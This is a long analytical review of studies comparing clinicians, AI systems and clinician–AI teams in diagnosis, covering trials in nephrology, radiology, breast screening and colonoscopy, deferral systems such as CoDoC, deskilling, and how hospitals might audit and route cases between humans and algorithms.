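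Few studies of clinicians working with language models can be pooled. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified, but only two reported comparable figures for accuracy. Together these two suggest that clinicians with AI are right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the data are compatible with both a large harm and a large benefit. Two studies with composite scores for diagnosis and treatment showed an improvement of 4.9 points, but the range predicted for a new study runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always beat it.

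### Teams that beat the clinicians but not the AI

Newer trials fit this pattern. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, prepared descriptions of difficult kidney cases, including images. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's first three. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time. Doctors in the other group answered, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Their final answers were right 57.5% of the time. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

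The doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestions, much less often than the other group. They may have put less effort into answers they knew they could revise. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the AI's help than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

In 178 instances, a doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor switched to the right diagnosis in only 85 of them. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include answers on which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so this probably understates how often wrong advice misled doctors. Still, the doctors clearly lost far more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They had the same vignettes as GPT-5 and no private facts about the patient that could justify those rejections, so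 they had failed to learn when to follow the AI.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI answers first. They adapted GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on both. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six vignettes in an hour, and two graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale for its diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. Doctors averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and then revised, and 85% when they saw the analysis first.

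The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Among doctors who saw it second, the AI's opinion raised scores on these items in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The review of 52 clinical studies also found that clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first.

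The figure for the AI alone is less certain. It comes from 30 answers, five for each vignette, according to *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the work. The average was 87%, and the 90% in the abstract appears to be the median. Neither group of doctors beat the AI, but the AI gave too few answers for the trial to show that the doctors did worse.

Each order also makes one of the two opinions less independent. Doctors who see the AI's analysis first never record an opinion of their own. When the doctor goes first, the AI tends to repeat the doctor's diagnoses, and it did so even though it was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's. The AI's list of next steps also included all of the doctor's recommendations in 52% of sampled cases when it went second, compared with 24% when it went first. A paired-error audit avoids both problems by keeping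 the two opinions separate.

All the doctors in this trial worked from the written case, so the AI's lead over unaided doctors can't come from facts about the patient that they lacked. Some evidence also suggests that the way doctors use an AI can improve. In an earlier trial with the same vignettes and scoring, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors an ordinary chatbot and found no significant benefit, although the AI alone scored about as well as in the later trial. The new design may have made the difference, or the doctors may have become more used to AI. About 8% of doctors in the later trial had never used such a model, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

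Radiologists reading scans can fall short of an AI in the same way. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) asked 11 radiologists to predict whether a brain tumour would brighten after an injection of contrast dye, using only scans from before the injection. The researchers checked the predictions against scans taken after the injection. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tumours that brighten and the accuracy on those that don't.

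| Task | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap to the AI that the team closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney diagnosis | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| General diagnosis, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| General diagnosis, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Brain tumours | 69.8% | 74.3% | 82.4% | 36% |

The brain-tumour model was right on 92% of the tumours that brightened and 73% of those that didn't, compared with 80% and 52% for the radiologists. This is a substitute profile, at least when the tumours are divided this way. The radiologists and the model had the same images, so the model's lead comes from signs that the radiologists hadn't learned to use fully. They had little reason to learn them, because in ordinary work they can usually get the answer from the later scan. The model came from a project with scans of about 11,000 patients. Training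 radiologists on cases with known outcomes might narrow the gap, but the study didn't try this.

The radiologists took an average of 31 seconds per reading with the AI's help and 46 without it. A hospital might therefore want the AI to save time, even if its radiologists added nothing to the AI's accuracy.

### Teaching clinicians when to trust the AI

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to correct radiologists' reluctance to follow an AI. Eight radiologists judged from MRI scans whether 75 patients had clinically significant prostate cancer, with biopsies as the reference standard. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. Their final answers were better than their first ones but not as good as the AI's predictions.

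At least 30 days later, the researchers told each radiologist how accurate they had been alone, how accurate the AI had been, and how accurate the two had been together. The radiologists then judged 100 cases, half of them new, with the AI's prediction visible from the start. They followed the AI more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Both the feedback and the timing of the prediction had changed, so we can't tell which made them follow the AI more. Overall scores also do little to help a radiologist decide which predictions to accept. Radiologists might learn that better from confirmed diagnoses for individual cases.

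The prostate AI ranked a patient with cancer above one without it 91% of the time on its training cases, but only 73% and 79% of the time on the two sets of test cases. A drop this large suggests that it had partly memorised its 1,211 training cases. Some of the training labels also came from human readers or another AI instead of biopsies. More cases with better labels would probably improve the AI and might eliminate some of the errors that radiologists can now correct.

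In the kidney and prostate studies, clinicians' main problem was following the AI too little, but clinicians can also follow it too much. Amoei and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. This is automation bias, which general teaching about AI evidently didn't prevent. Practice may not be enough either, since it didn't make the trainees in the lung cancer experiment better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers.

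This loss must be weighed against clinicians' gains from correct advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another trial by Qazi and colleagues, in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians who had taken an AI course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. We can't tell from either trial's figures whether the physicians added anything to the AI. On cases where its advice is wrong, the AI alone gets nothing right, so physicians do better than it even if it often misleads them. A hospital needs to know whether physicians keep enough of the AI's correct answers on the other cases to do better than it overall.

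### Combining the opinions by formula

The results look better for complementarity when a formula, not a clinician, makes the final decision. In the brain-tumour study, the researchers also gave the model each radiologist's prediction and confidence, and the model's balanced accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%. Ruffle and colleagues conclude that AI supported by experts may help patients most. The evidence for this is weak because the confidence intervals overlap, running from 77% to 87% for the model alone and from 79% to 89% with the radiologist's opinion.

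Part of the gain may also have come from a change of cutoff. With the radiologist's opinion, the model correctly classified five percentage points more of the tumours that didn't brighten and one point fewer of those that did. The chance that it ranked a tumour that brightened above one that didn't hardly changed, rising from 90.8% to 91.4%. If changing the model's cutoff alone could have produced the same trade-off, the radiologists added little.

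In the prostate study, a majority vote among the radiologists who had used the AI beat the AI alone. But voting removes many individual errors even without AI. To find out what the AI contributed, one would compare this vote with a majority vote of the same radiologists before they saw its predictions.

The best evidence for combining opinions by formula comes from Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 vignettes from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis, and 40,762 answers from physicians. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, read the same vignettes and listed five diagnoses for each. A program matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis earned points for its place in each list: 1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The researchers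 weighted each list's points by the accuracy of the physician or model that made it, and ranked the diagnoses by their total points.

Adding one physician's answer improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. We can estimate from the published ranges how the errors overlap for the model that missed the fewest diagnoses. We count a judge as right if the correct diagnosis appears anywhere in the list.

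| Compared with the best model | Both right | Only physicians right | Only model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 41% | 10% | 25% | 24% |
| Five physicians combined | 59% | 19% | 7% | 15% |

The model is right on 66% of the cases, more often than one physician (51%) but less often than five physicians together (78%). The possible gain is 10 points with one physician and 7 with five. Some of the physicians' improvement may come from having more diagnoses on the list, since a physician could list only one while the models always gave five.

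The physicians also seem to have contributed more than lucky guesses. Two language models often gave the same wrong first diagnosis, while a model and a physician did so much less often. A second model would therefore have repeated more of the first one's errors than a physician did. But adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The platform's editors had checked that each vignette contained enough information to support the right diagnosis, and the physicians had no information that the models lacked. If the editors were right, both the models' and the physicians' misses were learning failures. A single physician found the diagnosis in 30% of the cases that the best model missed, and five physicians together found it in 55%. Zöller and colleagues suggest that some weaknesses of language models may be inherent and may remain after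 further training. Their study can't test this because it didn't change the models, which are now more than two years old.

The benefit in practice would probably be smaller. The editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, which left out many of the straightforward patients doctors see every day, and the authors regard the gains they measured as an upper bound. No physician in the study saw a model's answer. If physicians had made the final decisions, they might have rejected many useful corrections, as the doctors in the kidney trial did.

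### Whether the AI leads on every kind of case

Few studies report their results in enough detail to show an accuracy profile. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) did so in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*. They compared physicians with PULSE, a medical language model that also searches the scientific literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal and metabolic disease. The physicians and PULSE each gave a first diagnosis and three alternatives.

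| | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among the four |
|---|---|---|
| One senior specialist | 66% | 83% |
| PULSE | 57% | 79% |
| Junior specialists | 35% | 58% |
| Residents | 23% | 31% |

The researchers sorted the diseases into three levels of rarity. A junior specialist's odds of being right fell by 31% with each step towards the rarest level, and the juniors were right only about a quarter of the time on diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. Huang and colleagues describe PULSE as stable across the levels because its decline was not statistically significant. But its odds of being right fell by 22% per step, which is close to the juniors' decline. PULSE gave one answer for each case, while several junior specialists answered each one, so the study was much less likely to detect a decline in PULSE's accuracy and doesn't show that rarity leaves it unchanged.

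It does give some evidence against the idea that people keep an advantage on rare diseases, as the rare-conditions study of chest X-rays did. PULSE was well ahead of the juniors overall, and its lead did not seem to shrink as the diseases became rarer. Everyone worked from the same case file, and on the rarest diseases the senior specialist did much better than the juniors. The files therefore held enough information for more of the right diagnoses, which the juniors had not learned to recognise. (If any of the cases had appeared in print, PULSE's literature search might have found the answer itself, which would exaggerate how well it reasons.)

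Five junior specialists then tried again after seeing PULSE's output. When their first diagnosis was wrong, they switched to the right one 35% to 47% of the time, similar to the rate in the kidney trial. They also sometimes adopted PULSE's errors.

The clearest sign of a substitute profile comes from primary care. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested Doctorina, an AI product that interviews patients and proposes a diagnosis and treatment. Doctorina, eight physicians in Poland and four general-purpose language models each held consultations in Polish with simulated patients for 150 invented cases. Six of the nine authors work for A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, apparently the company behind Doctorina, so they have an interest in the result.

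| Complexity of the case | Cases | Doctorina right | Physicians right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 97 | 83.5% | 63.9% |
| Middle | 38 | 78.9% | 47.4% |
| Highest | 15 | 80.0% | 36.7% |

Doctorina outperformed the physicians at every level of complexity and, over all the cases, outperformed each of the eight individually. Its lead seems to grow with complexity, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the lead may be constant. The four general-purpose models also chose the right diagnosis more often than the physicians (67% to 79%, compared with 57%), which makes it less likely that the authors' interest in Doctorina explains the whole difference. But the ranking depends on the scoring. When the researchers also accepted diagnoses from a list of reasonable alternatives, the physicians scored 85%, higher than two of the four models.

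Physicians might still be right on some cases that Doctorina got wrong. Doctorina missed 27 diagnoses. At least one of the other four AI systems got 19 of these right, and all five got the other eight wrong. On seven of those eight, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. A hospital that could always pick the right answer from the five systems would therefore gain at most one case in 150 by adding these physicians. A hospital with Doctorina alone could gain as many as 20 cases, or 13 percentage points, if physicians were right on all 19 of the cases that another system got right. We can't work out from the published counts how many of those 19 cases physicians did get right.

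One or two physicians saw each case. Given their overall accuracy, we would expect about two of the eight cases to be missed by every physician who saw them if the physicians' errors were unrelated to the AI systems'. The actual number was seven, so the physicians and the AI systems shared these errors. The cases may have been unusually hard, or some of the reference diagnoses may have been wrong. A reference diagnosis should be checked if all five AI systems and every physician who saw the case reject it.

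This study is harder to interpret than those with fixed vignettes, because each judge chose which questions to ask. A physician who missed a diagnosis may have misunderstood the patient's answers or never asked the question that mattered. In both cases the physician could have obtained the same facts as Doctorina, so neither involves contextual information available to only one side. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could give Doctorina's record of the consultation to a physician and the physician's record to Doctorina. If the physician did much better with Doctorina's record, the physician's errors came mostly from the questions asked.

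Invented patients and prepared vignettes also give clinicians no chance to use what they might notice at the bedside. There are many such tests and few realistic ones. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only 19 of those with real-world data were randomized trials. They also report that the models beat people in 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. In a realistic task, a clinician may know facts about the patient that nobody gave the model. A more experienced clinician may instead have learned more from the facts that both the clinician and the model have.

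## Choosing who decides and repeating the tests

Tests for missing information and failed learning rarely show for certain why a human does better on some cases and an algorithm on others, but each likely cause suggests a different plan.

| Likely cause | Who decides for now | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The human has contextual information | The human, on the cases it affects | Record the information for the algorithm, if possible |
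| The algorithm failed to learn | The human, on the cases it hasn't learned | Retrain the algorithm and measure again |
| The human failed to learn | The algorithm, where it is more accurate | Teach the human, or automate those cases |
| None: the algorithm is at least as good everywhere and the human adds nothing to it | The algorithm | Ask what else the human is there for |

An algorithm may do badly on some cases because it lacks information or because it failed to learn. Either way, the human should take those cases at first, so a hospital can start doing this before it knows the cause. It needs to know the cause only for decisions that are hard to undo.

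If the algorithm lacks a fact, it may be able to ask for it. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave language models synthetic cases with incomplete evidence and let them decide, ask for more information or hand the patient to a clinician. Counting requests separately from handovers revealed differences between models that would have been hidden if the models could only answer or abstain. Asking makes sense for information a nurse can type in, such as a list of medicines, but it won't help with what a clinician notices at the bedside and can't put into words.

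If the human failed to learn, the choice between teaching and automating depends on how well teaching works. The workshop for medical trainees closed only about a fifth of the gap between them and the AI. Before automating, the hospital should also check whether the human has contextual information.

### What a less accurate human can still do

One reason to keep a human involved is accountability. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) gives competing forecasts for 2035. In all of them, AI reads many more routine scans with little human involvement and the radiologist remains the accountable clinical authority, but they differ on nearly everything else. In one forecast, radiologists are legally accountable for AI-processed reports that go out under their names. Signing a report doesn't make it more accurate, though, and a hospital could instead make a radiologist answerable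 for the algorithm's overall performance without asking them to reread every scan.

Another reason is to notice when the algorithm breaks. Suppose an algorithm is right on 94% of scans and a radiologist on 85%, and their errors on a yes-or-no question are independent. They disagree on about 19% of scans. If a new scanner then cuts the algorithm's accuracy to 70%, they disagree on 36%. A radiologist who reads 50 randomly chosen scans a week would see disagreements rise from about 10 to about 18. That is enough to prompt an investigation within a week or two, even though the radiologist is normally less accurate than the algorithm and can't tell from any single disagreement which of them is wrong.

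### Comparing the arrangements

A hospital can automate every decision, route each case to one judge, show the clinician the algorithm's opinion (assistance), or have the clinician record an opinion before seeing the algorithm's.

Breast screening provides the most direct comparison. In many European countries two radiologists read each mammogram, so researchers can work out what happens if an AI does part of their work. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations. In the table, 1 means no change from conventional reading, and brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

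| Arrangement | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| AI determines how many radiologists, if any, read each mammogram | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07) | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) |
| AI replaces one of the two radiologists | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.05) | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.39) |
| Radiologists see the AI's marks | 1.31 (0.90 to 1.91) | No higher |

Letting the AI sort the mammograms reduced the number of initial readings by 44% to 70%. Replacing one radiologist may save less work than it seems, because somebody has to settle the disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist. Only two studies tested assistance, so its apparent advantage could easily be due to chance. Most of the 13 studies reused old readings, so the radiologists couldn't learn from the AI or become careless because of it. These results are therefore a better guide to how an arrangement works at first than to how it works after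 a few years.

The pooled figures don't include full automation, but Sossavi and colleagues list results for it from a prospective Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues. Per 1,000 examinations, two radiologists found 4.50 cancers and recalled 29.3 women. The AI alone found 4.43 and recalled 15.5, and the AI with one radiologist found 4.70 and recalled 28.0. Adding the radiologist to the AI meant about 46 more recalls for each extra cancer found. The AI alone might recall more women in ordinary use, because radiologists in the study met to discuss disputed mammograms. Still, a screening service needs figures like these to judge the value of its remaining radiologist, and few studies provide them.

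A hospital can also automate only the clearest cases. The press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 old mammograms. The AI gave each one a probability of cancer and a separate measure of its certainty. It decided alone on the 38% where it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. Detection and recall rates hardly changed. The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so these women would make up a larger share of the cases radiologists read. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that AI can handle an average of 42% without a human, but the studies range from 15% to 99.8%, largely depending on how the researchers chose the patients.

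### How a system learns when to defer

In a deferral system, the algorithm decides each case unless a rule sends that case to a clinician. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, CoDoC, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic AI and doesn't use the images. For each past case, it learns from the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

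An invented set of 1,000 past cases shows the idea.

| AI's score | Cases | AI right | Clinician right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 600 | 590 | 560 | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 255 | Clinician |
| Above 0.7 | 100 | 92 | 85 | AI |
| All | 1,000 | 892 | 900 | 937 right in total |

Counting right answers works badly when a disease is rare, because clearing everyone then scores well. CoDoC instead gives a weight λ to the share of sick patients it catches and 1 − λ to the share of healthy patients it clears. Where the AI would call a scan with score z positive, handing it over helps if

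(1 − λ) × P(z and clinician says no | healthy) > λ × P(z and clinician says no | sick).

The left side is the benefit from false alarms the clinician would prevent, and the right side is the harm from sick patients the clinician would miss. Where the AI's prediction would be negative, the corresponding condition compares the sick patients the clinician would catch with the false alarms the clinician would add. With few sick patients to learn from, many cutoffs fit the past cases equally well, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. With fewer than about 1,000 cases, this worked better than searching for the best cutoffs.

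Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work theoretical because it used only historical data. The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to those radiologists | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The combination did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone. (The reduction in false alarms is 25% in the abstract, but about a fifth by these figures.) Among women over 70, the AI wrongly recalled many more healthy women than the radiologist did. CoDoC deferred more often on this age group, although it had no access to the women's ages, but it still didn't beat the radiologist on them.

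The tuberculosis results help explain why a human and an algorithm complement each other. Five commercial systems and a group of three radiologists read chest X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, with a laboratory test as the reference standard. Deferring some cases to the radiologists improved three of the systems. For the two strongest, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could help much, even one fitted to the test cases. All five systems had only the X-rays, and these two read them well enough that deferring to the radiologists added almost nothing. Much of the radiologists' advantage over the other three therefore probably came from those systems' failure to learn what the X-rays show. The strongest system alone also caught more tuberculosis and cleared more healthy people than any of the three weaker systems did with radiologists' help. A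 screening centre using one of those three would have done better to buy the strongest system than to pay radiologists to read some of the X-rays.

Later systems give the clinician information along with the case. In one by Strong and colleagues, described in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model passes on uncertain cases with its main reasons for and against the diagnosis. This may save time, but the clinician's opinion is no longer independent. The system is now assisting the clinician, which can bring back the problems that routing avoids.

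Other work allows for changes in the human over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a deferral method with experts whose accuracy and availability shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper's system learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a day or week and updates this pattern from recent results. On chest X-rays, it ranked a patient with a finding above one without it about 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a system that ignored the time. The radiologist was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to compare, so the real gain is probably smaller.

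Mou and colleagues point out that such systems observe the expert only on the cases the systems hand over. A system that rarely defers to a tired radiologist won't detect when the radiologist has recovered. Handing over a few extra cases at random would fix this, and would also let a hospital measure how well radiologists do on the cases the AI now decides.

### The argument for separate roles

In 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in the journal *Radiology* that hospitals should stop trying to merge the two judges' work. Their reasoning, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), is that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so they disregard some of its good advice and follow some of its bad advice. They propose three ways to divide the work:

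- The AI goes first, for example by preparing the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital allocates cases by complexity and clarity, some to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both.

Only the last is routing in the sense used here. The others give the two judges different tasks, so they don't require anyone to know which judge is better at diagnosing which scans. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot studies in real clinics and a new way of certifying AI for clinical use.

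The chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists, which Rajpurkar co-authored, supports their account of the problem. But if radiologists can learn to use the AI's predictions better, separating their work from the AI's gives up the benefit of two opinions on the same scan. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a compromise that Rajpurkar has since proposed. The AI reads the cases it is confident about, and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

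A practical objection is that a scan is hard to divide. Rad AI's *If AI Replaces Radiologists, Who Owns The Outcome?* argues that radiologists read a scan as a whole, looking for many possible findings at once, so AI can speed up their work without removing any part of it. Rad AI sells software to radiologists, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and it wasn't replying to Rajpurkar and Topol. But the same problem affects any plan to divide chest X-rays finding by finding. The objection is weaker in screening, where readers look for a single disease.

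### When clinicians stop disagreeing with the AI

All these choices rest on measurements of people and algorithms, both of which may change. Goldsmith-Pinkham's study of an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs covers 117,063 scans at eight hospital sites, which introduced the AI at different times. The share of the AI's flags that were rejected fell from 30% to 12% by the second year, which could reflect either learning or deference to the AI.

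The share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged stayed at 2% to 3%. It should have fallen if they had all stopped looking for themselves. But it did fall sharply for the typical radiologist, so a minority may account for most of these diagnoses. Staff turnover may also explain part of the change, because the average radiologist appears in the data for less than two years. Among the radiologists most inclined to disagree, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year but was back to about 50% by the fifth, so a hospital that measured only in the second year would have missed the reversal.

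An invented example shows what the hospital would need to know. Out of every 100 clots that the AI flags, 85 are real.

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | All rejections | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 10 | 30 | 75 |
| Second year, after learning | 2 | 10 | 12 | 93 |
| Second year, after deferring more | 8 | 4 | 12 | 81 |

Accuracy rises in both second-year rows, so an improvement doesn't prove that anyone has learned. A radiologist who accepted every flag would be right 85 times. Radiologists who merely defer more will approach 85 but never exceed it, while those who have learned which flags to reject can do better than the AI.

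To fill in such a table, the hospital has to check a random sample of flags, including those that radiologists accepted. Follow-up scans aren't enough, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days and doctors chose who got them. The percentages imply that only about 26 of the patients scanned again had a flag the radiologist had rejected. In 31% of those 26 or so, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan, but it may have formed since the first. Hiding the alert until the radiologist has drafted a report would show what radiologists conclude without it.

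### When people lose skills

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors perform without AI once they are used to having it. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before the centres introduced AI and in 145 of 648 afterwards, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

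The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a confidence interval for the difference of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts, and that the doctors found cancer slightly more often, in 1.2% of patients compared with 0.8% before. A comment published with the study, quoted by Scimex, calls the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

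The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the study compares different patients at different times, and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed in either period. A few months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off. The study does not conclude that doctors should avoid AI.

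If the loss is real, it can create a complement profile. Suppose a radiologist is right on 92% of common findings and 85% of rare ones, while an algorithm is right on 90% and 60%. Common findings are again 80% of cases. The radiologist is better on both kinds and is right on 90.6% of all cases. The hospital still gives the common findings to the algorithm to save time, and after a year without practice the radiologist is right on only 84% of common findings.

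The radiologist and the algorithm are now each better than the other on some kinds of case. The radiologist alone would be right on 84.2% of all cases and the algorithm alone on 84%, while routing achieves 89%. A new study would find that routing is almost five points more accurate than the better of the two, although the hospital is less accurate than it was when the radiologist read everything. To recognise this decline, the hospital needs a record of the radiologist's accuracy from before the algorithm arrived. Leaving some common findings to the radiologist, without the algorithm's help, would keep the radiologist in practice and let the hospital measure their unaided accuracy later.

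### When to repeat the audit

The overlap between the two judges' errors can also change. Amoei and colleagues warn of "complementarity drift", in which a model becomes more accurate on average but complements clinicians less well, because its errors move to the cases that clinicians also get wrong or because clinicians start to defer to it. They illustrate this with an invented paired-error audit, in which the original model was wrong on 75 of 1,000 cases and shared 15 of those errors with the clinician. If an update is wrong on only 60 cases but shares 35 of those errors, the model's accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94%. But the highest accuracy that routing could reach falls from 98.5% to 96.5%, so the possible gain over the model alone falls from 6 points to 2.5.

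They propose six stages of oversight for language models that advise clinicians.

| Stage | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Procurement | Makes the purchase conditional on evidence of how the model fails, the right to test it and access to its logs |
| Assurance before use | Runs the paired-error audit on its own cases and decides whether to go ahead |
| Workflow design | Has clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's |
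| Targeted oversight | Reviews risky cases, such as rare or urgent conditions and answers with unsupported citations |
| Continuous surveillance | Recounts the errors on samples from practice and watches for more shared errors or fewer clinician errors that the model catches |
| Accountability and updates | Names people who can pause the model and must order a new audit when needed |

Their rule requires a new audit after any material change to the model's version and after any safety signal. The clot and colonoscopy studies suggest that the rule should also cover the people using the model. A hospital should also repeat the audit once clinicians have used the model for some months, then perhaps yearly, and after any large change in its staff, its patients or the information it gives the model. Months of use, or any of these changes, could turn a complement profile into a substitute one,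 or the reverse.

A clinician's recorded first opinion may understate the clinician's unaided skill, as it seems to have done in the kidney trial. The repeat audit should therefore include some cases where clinicians know they won't get an AI opinion afterward.

Each audit should also include a random sample of cases on which the clinician and the model agree. Reviewing only disagreements will never uncover a shared error, and a hospital that measures success by agreement may mistake a growing number of shared errors for progress. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in shared errors from 1.5% to 2.5% of cases, the hospital would need a sample of about 3,100 cases in each audit. A small hospital could pool its cases with those of others that use the same version of the model, but pooling would hide differences between the hospitals' clinicians.
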